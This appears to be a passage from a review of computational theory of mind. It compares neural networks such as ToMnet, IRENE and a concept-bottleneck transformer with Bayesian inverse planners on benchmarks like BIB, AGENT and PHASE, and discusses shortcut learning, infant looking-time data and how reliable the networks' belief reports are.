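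When the training examples were representative of the test cases, the networks were about as accurate as SIPS in the later part of each action sequence, and far faster. This speed is expected of amortized inference, whereas SIPS has to plan again for every new case. SIPS was more accurate early in the sequences, and also when the training examples were less like the test cases.

Late in a sequence, the goal is often clear from the current situation. If someone has stacked three of the four letters of a word, for example, a network can learn to predict the word. Early on, the observer has seen only a few moves and must work out what they could be for, and planning helps with that. This explanation fits Mann's results but goes beyond them. Whether or not it is right, the networks fell behind SIPS early in the sequence, when an assistant could help most.

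Mann's networks also relied on a formal description of the domain, of the same kind that SIPS uses, with each symbolic state converted into an array of numbers. They had no hand-written account of how agents plan, but someone still had to specify which facts about the world could matter.

Mann proposed combining the two methods by having a network quickly suggest likely goals and SIPS check them by planning. Amado et al. (2023), in *Robust Neuro-Symbolic Goal and Plan Recognition*, later built related systems that use learned statistics to compensate for missing or unreliable observations and a planning model to infer the goal. On problems with both noise and many missing observations, these systems did better than a planning model or machine learning alone. This result supports the general idea but doesn't test Mann's particular design.

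### Could a network pass without inferring anything?

A network may predict an agent correctly by using a shortcut, a surface regularity that gives right answers without the inference the test is meant to measure. Researchers raised doubts of this sort soon after ToMnet appeared. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (Aru and Vicente, 2018) compared what brains and machines learn from and concluded that simply scaling up the methods of the time would probably not produce human-level theory of mind.

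Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, developed the point into an objection to the whole line of experiments. They argue that a system can be trained to play Go by training it on Go, but no task can be solved only with theory of mind, so researchers choose tasks that people would solve that way. The network is trained only to score well, so if positions and distances are enough for a high score, it doesn't need to represent anyone's beliefs.

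Aru and colleagues give the example of a game in which a subordinate agent should take a banana only when its dominant rival cannot see it. Trained agents learned to do this. A rule based on how far away the rival is and which way it faces would produce the same behaviour, though a person watching would probably say that the subordinate works out what its rival sees. Aru and colleagues suggest that networks watching a simulated false-belief test, as ToMnet did, could use a similar shortcut based on positions and distances. They say only that the networks could have used these shortcuts, and do not show that any did.

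The rule "if the swap happens more than a few squares from the agent, ignore it" would produce roughly the pattern of predictions that Rabinowitz and colleagues found in ToMnet. If the agent sees only the nearest few squares, the rule also correctly describes what it knows, and an observer with a hand-written model of the agent's eyesight would make the same predictions. The rule and the model would give different predictions only if something changed, for example if someone gave the agent a camera on a far wall. The hand-written model would then need one new fact about what the agent can see, while the network would need new examples.

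Aru and colleagues also point out that the problem is not limited to machines. Psychologists have argued for years about whether chimpanzees and infants who pass such tests understand other minds or follow simple cues, and adults use rules of thumb when busy. So a network that uses shortcuts may still resemble people in some respects. The comparison is fair, but the resemblance would not help the network cope with unfamiliar situations.

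### Does wider training remove the shortcuts?

One reply is to train the network on a wider range of agents. If some agents see much further than others, a single rule about distance won't work for all of them, and the network has to learn how far each one can see. ToMnet's success with mixed populations of random agents gives this reply some support, since training on the mixture made it learn something more general than either kind of agent required.

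Aru and colleagues doubt that harder tasks are enough. Even Hanabi, a card game that depends on guessing what the other players know, has statistical regularities that a network could exploit. They prefer open-ended environments, where agents cooperate and compete in many tasks, as children do. But they don't think theory of mind would simply "pop out" of such an environment, and they say networks might also need built-in biases like an infant's attention to faces and eyes.

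*Standoff* allows a more direct test of the reply. Michelson and colleagues based it on competitive feeding, a test for chimpanzees. Two of five boxes hold treats of different sizes, which may then be swapped. An opponent watches, but a wall sometimes blocks its view. The opponent is closer to the boxes, so it gets any treat that both players choose. If the opponent knows where the large treat is, the player should take the small one. If the opponent missed a swap, it may go to the wrong box and leave the large treat free.

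The opponent can have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat, which makes nine combinations. The researchers generated 47,040 different trials and trained an ordinary recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and has no special parts for beliefs. It chose the right box at least 97% of the time on the kinds of trial it had trained on, including when it trained on all nine combinations.

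After narrower training, the network did well on an unfamiliar combination of beliefs when the right choice was usually the same size of treat as in training, and badly otherwise. A network that had learned "if there is an opponent, take the small treat" would behave in much this way. Michelson and colleagues conclude that their network tends to learn shallow patterns. This is much more direct evidence of shortcuts than the possibilities Aru and colleagues list.

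So wider training does fix the errors. But Michelson and colleagues warn that a network trained on every combination may have memorized a rule for each situation, and that its high score cannot rule this out because no unfamiliar beliefs remain to test it on. In general, every new kind of case added to the training set removes a case that could have shown whether the network had learned to infer beliefs. This hardly matters for a machine that will only ever encounter the nine combinations, but it matters a great deal for an assistant in somebody's home, where nobody can list the combinations in advance.

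### Replacing the rules one at a time

A network that fails a trial in *Standoff* may have misjudged what the opponent saw, misjudged what the opponent concluded, or lost track of a treat, and the failed trial does not show which. To find out, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, wrote a rule-based player with a separate module for each job. Some modules locate the treats and check whether the opponent is present and can see. Others work out what the player and the opponent each believe, and which box each will choose.

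With all its rules in place, the player chose correctly on every trial. The researchers then replaced one module at a time with random output. Every replacement caused errors on some kind of trial, so the player needed all its modules. Among the modules that model the opponent, replacing the one that infers what the opponent could see caused the most errors on the hardest trials, which include all those with false beliefs.

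Next, the researchers replaced the modules with small networks. These learned only from whether the final choice of box was right, without labels for what the opponent had seen or believed. Training started with trials without an opponent, then added opponents that knew everything, and then opponents that had missed the large treat or both treats. The hardest trials appeared only in the test. For each version, the researchers trained 20 networks, selected the three that did best on held-back training examples, and tested those.

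A network that located the treats for the player itself stayed almost perfect on new kinds of trial, even after training without opponents. A network that inferred the opponent's beliefs also did well on the hardest trials if its training had included some simple cases of ignorance. The network that inferred what the opponent could see did worst. After training on the simpler trials, the player that used it was right on only 40 to 52% of the hardest ones, where guessing would give 20%.

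Narrow training does little to teach the module even its simple task, which is to detect, at each of five moments, whether a wall blocks the opponent's view. If every opponent in training knows everything, a player that assumes opponents always see everything makes no mistakes. An engineer can write the rule that a wall blocks the view in one line, but the network can learn it only from cases in which the wall changes the right choice.

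There are two reasons not to read too much into the figure. The network for the opponent's perception was the only one that never fully learned the task even when trained on every kind of trial, so its poor score may partly reflect difficulty in training rather than in generalizing. The module for the player's own beliefs also reached only 88% on new trials, although its training had included the same swaps. Michelson and colleagues suspect that placing a network among hand-written rules makes it harder to train, so their results may understate what a network could learn without those rules around it.

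They also tried to help the networks by having them learn about the opponent from the player's own experience. According to simulation theory, people understand others by imagining themselves in the same position. The researchers applied this idea by having the player's and opponent's modules share weights, so that whatever the player learned about its own beliefs would also apply to the opponent's. In some versions they also hid parts of the scene from the player, to give it experience of not knowing. Neither change consistently improved performance on new kinds of trial.

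A better training signal might help, such as having the opponent reveal its earlier belief after each wrong prediction, but Michelson and colleagues think a module might still fail on new trials. They also suggest that recurrent networks or transformers (the type used in language models) would handle sequences of events better than the simple networks in this study. But the network in *Standoff* was already recurrent, and it also failed on unfamiliar beliefs.

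## Tests with simple animations: infants, networks and inverse planners

Psychologists can't ask an infant what an agent wants, so they measure surprise. The infant watches an agent behave consistently several times, then sees one ending that fits what the agent seemed to want and another that doesn't. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect, so an infant who looks longer at the ending that doesn't fit has probably inferred something about the agent. This method, called violation of expectation, also works for programs, because researchers can measure how far an agent's movements depart from what the program predicted.

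In 2021, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues turned several infant experiments into the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, a test that both infants and machines can take. Lake, who had argued for built-in structure in 2016, was a coauthor.

### One trial, step by step

BIB's videos show simple shapes moving around a flat world, seen from above. In the preference task, an agent starts from the same place in eight successive videos. For example, it might go every time to a red object on the left rather than a blue one on the right. The objects then swap places for the test. In the expected ending, the agent goes right, to the red object. In the unexpected ending, it goes left as before, to the blue one.

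An observer that has inferred a preference for the red object will find the unexpected ending stranger, while one that only compares movements will find the expected ending stranger, because the agent has never gone right before. Most of BIB's tasks work like this, so a program that relies on how similar two videos look will often be wrong.

A program's surprise is its largest prediction error at any step of the ending. The program gets a pair of endings right if its surprise is greater for the unexpected one, and guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

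BIB also provides 28,000 training episodes, which are simpler than the test episodes. In some, an agent travels across the world to a single object. In others, two objects lie right beside the agent, and it consistently picks the same one. A program can therefore learn how agents travel and that they have preferences, but in no training episode does an agent travel to one object in preference to another. The program has to combine the two lessons for the test. No training episode has an unexpected ending either. These differences between training and test are a deliberate distribution shift, which the original tests of ToMnet lacked.

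### What surprised the infants

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed BIB videos to 11-month-olds over video calls while the parents kept their eyes closed. The main experiment included 58 infants, with 47 to 49 sessions for each of six tasks.

| Task | Event that might surprise the observer | Infants' looking times |
|---|---|---|
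| Preference | The agent goes to the other object after the two swap places | Longer |
| Several agents | The familiar agent, and not a newcomer, goes to the other object | No reliable difference |
| Inaccessible goal | The agent goes to the other object although its usual one is within reach | No reliable difference |
| Efficient agent | An agent that has always taken short routes makes a needless detour | Longer |
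| Inefficient agent | An agent that has always made needless detours makes another | No reliable difference |
| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key although no barrier blocks its object | No reliable difference |

The preference result is only just significant (p = 0.049), though a smaller, earlier experiment found a similar result (p = 0.040). The evidence that infants expect efficient agents to keep acting efficiently is stronger (p = 0.008).

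The other four results don't prove that infants lack these abilities. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the infants may not have understood what the key did, since they had never handled one like it. In the task with several agents, the newcomer appeared only in the expected ending and may have attracted attention simply because it was new. The walls also moved between videos in some tasks, so infants may have thought they were looking at a different place.

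BIB's right answers are based on earlier infant studies that used other materials, such as hands, toys and puppets. Infants who watched BIB's own videos reliably gave those answers in only two of the six tasks. A program that does well on all six therefore matches the account of infant psychology that BIB assumes, but it does more than these infants showed.

### Networks that learned the training tasks

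Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks modelled on ToMnet, two that predict the agent's next move and one that predicts the next frame of the video. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) used a video transformer, a newer type of network. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) introduced IRENE, a network that receives a list of the objects in each frame, with their positions, colours and shapes, and the spatial relations between them.

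The last column of the table gives the results of the inverse planner from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022). All figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

| Task | Three early networks | Video transformer | IRENE | Inverse planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3–48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
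| Several agents | 48.2–50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 74.0–81.6 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency: familiar detour | 92.8–99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Efficiency: detour of equal duration | 99.1–99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 50.1–73.8 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Key: no barrier | 98.8–99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Key: barrier that blocks nothing | 55.2–78.2 | 91.9 | 52.4 | 97.0 |
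| Key: barrier that sometimes blocks | 47.1–62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

In the preference task, two of the early networks usually predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, without using the eight videos they had just processed. The third scored only 26.3% because it had learned a preference for a place rather than an object. This is surprising because, in training, the objects' places varied while the agent kept choosing the same object.

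All three early networks were good at finding short routes, but two of them predicted short routes even for agents that had made needless detours eight times in a row, so they scored close to chance on the irrational agent. In the tasks with a key, the networks tended to predict that the agent would go straight to its object. This prediction gives nearly perfect scores when there is no barrier, but poor ones when the agent sometimes needs the key.

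The later networks did better on some tasks and worse on others. The video transformer learned that agents prefer particular objects, but not that a newcomer might have different preferences. IRENE was much better with newcomers and barriers that block the way, but was back at chance on the preference task. The best network for each task scored at least 74.9%, so learning from BIB's training videos can produce each of the right judgments fairly often, but no single network did well on every task. Bortoletto and colleagues also found that IRENE reached its best results only after training on all four types of training episode, and that training on one type didn't always help with the test task that most resembled it.

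Stojnić and colleagues compared the early networks with the infants by measuring the gap between each network's surprise and the infants' looking times across all six tasks. The gap was between 0.297 and 0.492 for the networks, and 0.143 for an imaginary observer that is never surprised. The observer's gap is small because the infants' reactions differed little in most tasks, but the networks' larger gaps still mean that their stronger reactions often did not match the infants'.

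### An inverse planner that learns about each agent

The planner by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is hierarchical, meaning it infers an agent's lasting traits as well as its goal in each video. The traits are how much the agent prefers each object and how efficiently it moves. The noise parameter β represents efficiency and can take five values from 0.2 to 0.8.

Before the planner has seen an agent, it treats all objects as equally likely goals. Its rule for learning preferences then works like this, as long as the agent's earlier goals are clear:

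P(next goal is g) = (1 + n) / (G + N)

G is the number of objects, N is the number of videos of this agent so far, and n is the number in which it went for object g. If there are two objects and the agent went for the red one in all eight videos, the probability that it will choose red again is (1 + 8) / (2 + 8) = 0.9. The designers wrote this rule by hand, whereas ToMnet learned a similar one from examples.

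If the agent then goes to the blue object, the probability of blue rises from 0.1 to almost 1, whereas if it goes to red, the probability of red rises only from 0.9 to almost 1. One of the planner's measures of surprise is the size of this change, which is about nine times as large for the unexpected ending.

The same rule covers new agents, because the planner keeps a separate record for each agent. A new agent has a probability of 0.5 of wanting each object, so its choice of blue is less surprising. For the inaccessible goal, the designers added a step that sets the probability of any unreachable object to zero and rescales the rest. If a wall surrounds the red object, the probability of blue rises from 0.1 to 1 before the agent moves.

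The planner treats needless detours similarly. After eight of them, low values of β have become more probable, so a ninth is less surprising. If an agent that has always been efficient makes the same detour, the estimate of β changes sharply. The size of this change is the planner's second measure of surprise. The third is how improbable the agent's movements are under the model as a whole.

The planner scores above 94% on every task, but slightly lower than most networks on the two ordinary efficiency tasks. One possible reason is that it divides BIB's continuous world into cells, which loses some precision, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge.

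### AGENT: unfamiliar obstacles

The columns of the BIB table are hard to compare because the systems received different information. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) made a more even comparison in *AGENT*, a benchmark of 3D videos in which an agent walks, jumps or climbs past walls, ramps and gaps to reach an object.

AGENT has four scenarios, two of which resemble BIB's preference and efficiency tasks. In the third, the agent jumps while a screen hides part of its path. The screen then falls, revealing either a wall that explains the jump or nothing that explains it. In the fourth, the agent gets past a medium obstacle to reach one object, but gives up when the same obstacle stands in front of another. When both objects are about equally easy to reach, the observer should expect the agent to choose the one it made more effort to reach before.

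The inverse planner, called BIPaCK, rebuilds each scene in a physics engine, a program that simulates how objects move. It makes different guesses about how much the agent values each object and dislikes effort, and plans a path for each guess. Its surprise score depends on how far the agent's real path lies from the planned ones. The other system, ToMnet-G, is a version of ToMnet that represents each object separately. Both systems received the exact position and size of everything in the scene. From the training videos, the network learned to predict paths and the planner estimated quantities such as how much agents dislike effort.

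Shu and colleagues also asked 300 adults to rate how surprising the endings were. An individual adult was right about 91% of the time.

| Training | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| All types of video | 90% | 96% |
| One type left out | 65% | 94% |
| One whole scenario left out | 71% | 94% |

The network was about as accurate as an individual adult on familiar types of video, but much worse on unfamiliar ones. Oddly, it did better when a whole scenario was left out of training than when a single type was left out. This may be because it could still learn from the three other scenarios, whereas in the test with one type left out, Shu and colleagues trained a separate network on each scenario.

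One type of video contrasts an agent that gets past a wall properly with one that goes straight through it. When this type was missing from training, ToMnet-G got only 5% of the pairs right, nearly always rating the agent that went through the wall as less surprising. It got all of them right when this type was included in training.

The network also used shortcuts on familiar videos. In two of the four types of preference video, the less preferred object always lay behind the harder obstacle, so the network could predict the agent's choice from the obstacles alone. It scored 100% on both. On the other two types, where the obstacles could not be used to predict the choice, it scored 57% and 67% even though it had trained on them.

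BIPaCK did worst on small obstacles, scoring between 75% and 85%. It had estimated effort badly, so it sometimes predicted that an agent would walk round an obstacle when the agent jumped over it. The estimate came from the training videos, so this planner too can carry a mistake from training into the test.

### When appearances are enough

People may also judge social situations partly from visual cues. SocialGNN, a network that Malik and Isik introduced in 2023, uses visual information about the agents and objects in a scene and has no explicit model of goals or planning. *Investigating the neural computations underlying visual social inference* (Malik, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports that SocialGNN and an inverse planner called SIMPLE each explain some of the variation in adults' judgments of social interactions that the other does not.

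A later comparison was less favourable to the network. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, tested both systems on PHASE, a set of 500 animations in which two agents push and carry objects, help each other or get in each other's way. The observer must choose each agent's goal from a list of 36 and judge whether the two are friendly, neutral or adversarial.

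SIMPLE starts with a guess about both agents' goals, their relationship and their physical strength. It simulates what the agents would do if the guess were right and compares the result with the video. It then picks a stretch of the video, usually one that the simulation matched poorly, and uses it to propose a better guess. After many rounds, the guesses it has kept show which explanations are most probable.

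Two hundred people judged the 100 test videos, and on average they correctly identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relationships. SIMPLE was the most accurate model, and its answers correlated with people's at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. The other models all had correlations below 0.6. They included SocialGNN, which Ying and colleagues had extended to name goals as well as relationships, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google that processes images and text. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so its result is weak evidence about what later models of its kind can do.

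SocialGNN did worst when two agents pulled the same object towards different corners. It classified none of these relationships correctly and often labelled them cooperative, because two agents moving along with one object look much like two agents carrying it together. SIMPLE got 91% of the relationships right in these videos but only 59% of the goals, compared with 76% for people. When one agent is pushing against another, the corner it is trying to reach can be hard to identify. Its path before the two made contact often shows this, but SIMPLE compares the simulation with the video moment by moment and can give that part too little weight.

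These results are compatible with the earlier finding that SocialGNN explains some human judgments. The original network predicted only relationships, and Ying and colleagues found that the alternatives to SIMPLE were much better at relationships than at goals. A viewer can often tell that two agents have nothing to do with each other just from seeing them move towards different things.

Brain scans give further evidence that people use both kinds of processing. The researchers measured which pairs of videos produced similar patterns of brain activity, then checked whether each model also treated those pairs as similar. In preliminary results from 2024, SocialGNN fitted better towards the back of the brain, in regions associated with social perception, and SIMPLE fitted better in regions further forward. *Both visual and theory-of-mind computations explain unique variance in the social brain*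 (Malik, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 25 people, found a less clear division. Each model explained variation in brain activity that the other did not, both in regions for social perception and in regions for theory of mind. An exploratory analysis suggested that visual processing comes before inference about goals.

Both brain studies are conference abstracts, and a similar pattern of activity does not prove that the brain performs the same computation as the model. But the findings make it less plausible that people work backwards through a planner every time they watch someone. Ying and colleagues themselves think SIMPLE is too slow to explain quick judgments, and they plan to train a network to approximate its answers.

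### What the inverse planners already had

The systems tested on BIB and AGENT started with very different amounts of information.

| System | Description of the scene | How the world works | Possible goals | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early BIB networks | Video frames | Learned | Learned | BIB training videos |
| IRENE | Exact list of objects | Learned | Learned | BIB training videos |
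| BIB inverse planner | Exact list of objects | Hand-written rules | Objects in the scene | 220 synthetic episodes |
| ToMnet-G | Exact positions and sizes | Learned | Learned | AGENT training videos |
| BIPaCK | Exact positions and sizes | Physics engine | Objects in the scene | AGENT training videos |

The exact description of the scene probably doesn't explain the planner's success. IRENE also had one but scored at chance on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a version of their planner that had to infer the state of the world from 3D observations performed about as well on a similar test.

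The 220 synthetic episodes gave the inverse planner a more serious advantage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made them similar to BIB's test, including implausible endings, and used them to set the weight of each measure of surprise. The networks never saw an implausible ending before the test. Bortoletto and colleagues declined to compare IRENE with the inverse planner for this reason, and because they considered the planner's assumptions too strong. This tuning can't explain the planner's whole lead, because a measure of surprise is only useful if the inferences behind it are good. But it means the last column of the BIB table comes from a slightly different test.

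In AGENT, BIPaCK's physics engine may have mattered as much as its agent model. Many of ToMnet-G's failures involved new physical situations, and an observer that doesn't represent walls as solid will misjudge agents even if it models preferences perfectly. Physics also seems to have mattered in PHASE. When Ying and colleagues removed it from their inverse planner, the planner identified only 35% of the goals correctly in scenes where the two agents had nothing to do with each other. Shu and colleagues suggest that networks might generalize better if they were first trained on a wide variety of physical scenes. Comparing BIPaCK with a network that has the same physics engine would be fairer than comparing it with ToMnet-G.

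The planners' least obvious advantage comes from their list of goals. BIB's preference task is meant to test whether an observer thinks that an agent wants an object or a place. But the inverse planner's designers included only objects in its goal space, so it could never conclude that the agent wanted to be on the left. If they had also included places, with the same prior probability, the eight familiar videos would have supported "the red object" and "the left side" almost equally, and the planner would have been close to guessing at the test.

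The assumption that agents want objects is reasonable in a model of infants, who seem to expect the same. But an assistant in a kitchen will also meet people who move the plates because they want an empty shelf.

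## A simulation with known beliefs and desires

In a simulation, researchers can record what each agent believed and wanted, because the program uses those values to generate the agent's behaviour. Doering and colleagues used such records to train a network that outputs an agent's beliefs and desires and uses them to predict where the agent is going. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021) argues for such outputs because most networks that model agents leave out mental states, which limits their use for assisting people or detecting when somebody is mistaken.

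An earlier paper, *HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), had shown the need for labels. It describes a network with three layers named after beliefs, desires and intentions. The network predicted simulated walkers' destinations much better than ToMnet did, but it was trained only to predict goals and reconstruct its input, so its "belief" layer did not have to represent what any agent believed.

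### Walkers with mistaken beliefs

The agents in the new simulation walk along a network of paths to one of 24 places. The places are divided into six categories of four: classes, food, study, socializing, exercise and home. Each agent has lasting preferences among the categories and among the places in each category, and it believes each place to be either open or closed. Every place is actually open, so any belief that a place is closed is false.

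For each trip, the simulator draws a category according to the agent's preferences, removes the places the agent believes are closed, and draws a destination from the rest. Suppose an agent looking for food would normally choose among the four food places with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If it thinks the first is closed, the other three probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The simulator then picks one of the few shortest routes, favouring the shorter ones.

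The observer sees part of an agent's route and has to name the destination. It may also receive routes from the same agent's other trips, ten that show the agent's general preferences and five that are recent. Differences between the two sets are the main clue to a false belief. If an agent often went to one café but has stopped going, it may think the café is closed. Preferences never change in this simulation, so the agent can't have tired of the food, as a real person might.

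The training data consist of 2,040 trips by 15 agents, with eight patterns of belief. In one pattern the agent thinks every place is open, and in the others it thinks three to five places are closed. The standard test uses 480 more trips by the same agents. Other tests use 15 new agents with different preferences, two new belief patterns, or both. The new patterns are a fairly mild distribution shift. One combines five places that agents in training had believed closed, but never all at once. The other includes two places that no agent in training had believed closed.

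### Five observers

The inverse planner scores each step of the route with the noisy-rationality rule. Its prior comes from counting where the agent went on the ten earlier trips, with a small allowance for places it did not visit. The researchers chose β using separate validation trips.

The other four observers are transformers that receive routes as lists of coordinates:

- The path-only network sees the current route and nothing else.
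- The history network also receives the agent's other trips.
- The reporting network has the same input as the history network, but also learns to report how much the agent prefers each place and whether it believes the place is open. It does not use these reports to predict the goal.
- The bottleneck network makes the same reports and has to use them. Its goal prediction receives 24 numbers for desires, 24 for beliefs, and a summary of the current route. Anything it has learned from the agent's other trips can affect the prediction only through those 48 numbers.

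Comparing the history network with the reporting network shows the effect of the extra labels. Comparing the reporting network with the bottleneck network shows the effect of requiring the network to use the reports.

The table gives top-1 accuracy, the percentage of trips on which the observer ranked the true destination first. Guessing would score about 4%, and always naming the place the agent had visited most often scored 12.3% on the standard test.

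| Observer | Standard test: half the route | Standard test: 90% | Standard test: full route | New agents and beliefs: half the route | New agents and beliefs: full route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planner | 34.8 | 67.7 | 93.1 | 39.8 | 94.2 |
| Path-only network | 28.0 | 51.5 | 44.4 | 27.5 | 43.8 |
| History network | 31.5 | 47.2 | 45.8 | 28.3 | 41.5 |
| Reporting network | 31.5 | 48.8 | 47.9 | 28.8 | 44.9 |
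| Bottleneck network | 36.3 | 58.5 | 55.6 | 38.0 | 55.9 |

### A network slightly ahead of the "upper limit"

Halfway along the route, the bottleneck network did slightly better on the standard test than the planner that Doering and colleagues treat as an approximate upper limit. This is possible because the planner has the movement rule but only ten trips from which to estimate an agent's preferences among 24 places. If the planner adds 1 to each count, a place the agent visited on four of the ten trips gets a prior of only 5/34, or 15%. The network has learned from labelled examples what agents' preferences tend to look like, so it may infer more from the same ten trips.

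The planner also has no variable for beliefs, so when the agent thinks a place is closed, the planner can't lower that place's probability. The simulator's rules are simple enough to write a planner that inverts all of them, including the choice of category and the false beliefs. That planner would be a better upper limit.

The network's lead was only 1.5 points on 480 trips, and it did not carry over to new agents. With new agents and familiar belief patterns, the planner was right 40.4% of the time at the halfway point and the bottleneck network 36.1%. The network's accuracy hardly changed between familiar and new agents, which is good evidence that it had not just memorized the 15 individuals in its training data.

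### Why the networks do badly at the end of the route

The full route includes the destination, so a person could find the answer by looking at the last point. The planner reaches 93.1%, but the bottleneck network reaches only 55.6%. The low score is partly because each network converts every point on the route into a list of numbers and then averages the lists. On a route of 40 points, the destination makes up one fortieth of the average, and nothing in the input marks it as the place where the agent stopped. The planner instead multiplies the probabilities of all the steps, and by the end of the route usually only one destination still fits.

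All four networks became less accurate over the last tenth of the route, even though they had more evidence. Doering and colleagues therefore consider the 90% point more informative than the end. At the 90% point, the planner was still nine points ahead of the bottleneck network, probably largely because it had the right movement rule. For an assistant, the halfway figures matter more than those at 90% or at the end.

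### Does using the reports improve accuracy?

The bottleneck network beats the reporting network everywhere in the table, and by nine points halfway along the route when both the agents and their beliefs are new. This is a little surprising, because the reporting network gets more information about the agent's history. Perhaps 2,040 trips are too few to learn which parts of that information matter, and the 48 numbers are a useful summary.

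But the advantage may not be reliable. The results in the table are averages over three training runs. In a robustness check with five runs, Doering and colleagues found the reporting network ahead, at 25.3% to 19.6%. When they repeated the check in a simulation with more false beliefs, the two networks were about equal at 30%. Accuracy in the first check was lower than in the main results, so the figures are not directly comparable, but which network does better seems to depend on details of the training. The researchers claim only that the bottleneck network is competitive and that people can edit its reports.

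### Editing desires and beliefs

The bottleneck network uses its reports to predict the goal, so a person can edit the reports to see how the prediction would change, as they can with an inverse planner's variables. Editing the reporting network's reports would not change its prediction. To run this kind of test on a large language model, researchers would first have to find where the model represents a goal.

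To test desires, Doering and colleagues replaced an agent's reported preferences but left the belief report and the half-finished route unchanged. The new preferences were those of an agent that wanted only one category, such as food, with the probability divided equally among the four food places. On average, the predicted probability of the new category rose by 34 percentage points. A less extreme set of preferences, averaged from the network's own reports, raised it by 15 points. The results for new agents were similar.

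To test beliefs, the researchers selected trips to one of the agent's three favourite places, marked the true destination as closed, and marked the other places in its category as open. The predicted probability of the destination fell, as it should, but only by 1.5 points for familiar agents and 2.4 points for new ones. When the researchers accounted for each agent having contributed many trips, the drop was no longer quite significant for familiar agents (p = 0.052) but was still significant for new ones (p = 0.0006).

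In this simulation, an agent never walks to a place it believes is closed, so the correct probability after the edit is zero. The network's estimate fell but stayed far above zero. The edit contradicts the route, since an agent that thought a café was closed wouldn't be halfway there. This may be why the effect on familiar agents was larger after a quarter of the route (2.0 points) than after three quarters (1.0 point).

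A harder test compared the edited predictions with what the simulated agents would do. Doering and colleagues edited the network's report at the halfway point, made the same change to the simulated agent's mind, and let the simulator choose a new destination. The network ranked that destination first in 6 to 22% of cases, depending on the kind of edit and the simulation. Its top five included the destination in 33 to 47% of cases, compared with 21% for five places picked at random. After a change of desire, however, the new destination must be one of the four places in the new category, so a top five that listed all four would always include it. In the simulation with few false beliefs, marking the original destination as closed did not lower the average probability the network gave it in this test.

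Researchers have found similar problems in other concept-based models, which are networks that base their predictions on properties a person can understand. For example, such a network might estimate whether a bird has a hooked beak and use this to identify the species. Many also have a side path for information that these estimates leave out. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that correcting a wrong estimate can make the final prediction worse. The network has learned to combine its own imperfect estimates with the side path, and a corrected estimate may not fit that combination.

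*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) is more optimistic about extra information of this kind. It argues that people can still usefully correct a network's reports if the corrections don't destroy the extra information and if each report contains the information about its own concept. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise accepts that a side path can legitimately make a network more accurate than its concepts alone would allow. The bottleneck network needs a side path, which is the summary of the current route, because an agent's general preferences and beliefs do not determine where it is going today.

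A direct check would be to replace the network's belief reports with the agents' true beliefs and measure whether its goal predictions improve. Doering and colleagues list such a replacement among their diagnostics but don't report the resulting accuracy.

### How good are the belief reports?

The belief reports were correct about 76.1% of the time. But agents in these trips believe only about 14% of places to be closed, so a program that always answered "open" would be correct about 86% of the time.

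Doering and colleagues therefore prefer a measure called false-belief F1, which considers only the places that the agent believes are closed or that the network reports as closed. It combines precision, the share of reported closures that are correct, with recall, the share of the agent's believed closures that the network finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The network's F1 score was 33.3%. The researchers point out that a program that called everything open would score 0%. One that called everything closed would have a recall of 100% and a precision of about 14%, for an F1 of about 24%. The network did better than both, though not by much. Its F1 had reached 40.4% early in training and then fell, which the researchers attribute to training increasingly emphasizing goal prediction.

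They suggest that the main problem is a shortage of false beliefs to learn from. In the second simulation, where false beliefs were more common, F1 was 52%, compared with 39% in a matching run of the original. This is weaker support than it appears, because F1 tends to rise when there are more closures to find. Agents in the second simulation believed about 30% of places were closed, so calling every place closed would score 46%.

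Doering and colleagues also trained a version of the bottleneck network without belief reports. Its accuracy was within one point of the full network's on both the standard test and the test with new agents. Removing the desire reports instead made predictions much worse, especially early in the route. The researchers explain that false beliefs seldom change the destination because they affect only a few places. The full network keeps the belief reports so that people can edit them.

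That is a reasonable purpose, but the network's accuracy is almost no evidence that its predictions after such edits are right. If predictions are just as good without the beliefs, training on goals does little to teach the network the effects of beliefs. The good results on new belief patterns don't show that it inferred those beliefs either, since it may have relied on preferences and the route. The researchers report results for the version without beliefs only on familiar patterns, so its accuracy on new ones is unknown.

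### Outside the simulation

Real records of people's movements lack the labels for preferences and beliefs that the bottleneck network needed. Doering and colleagues suggest estimating desires from the kinds of places people visit, and beliefs from when people change their routes after a public announcement that a service has closed. Someone who keeps walking to a closed station probably hasn't heard the news. These signals would be noisy for any one person but might be usable for training when combined across many people.

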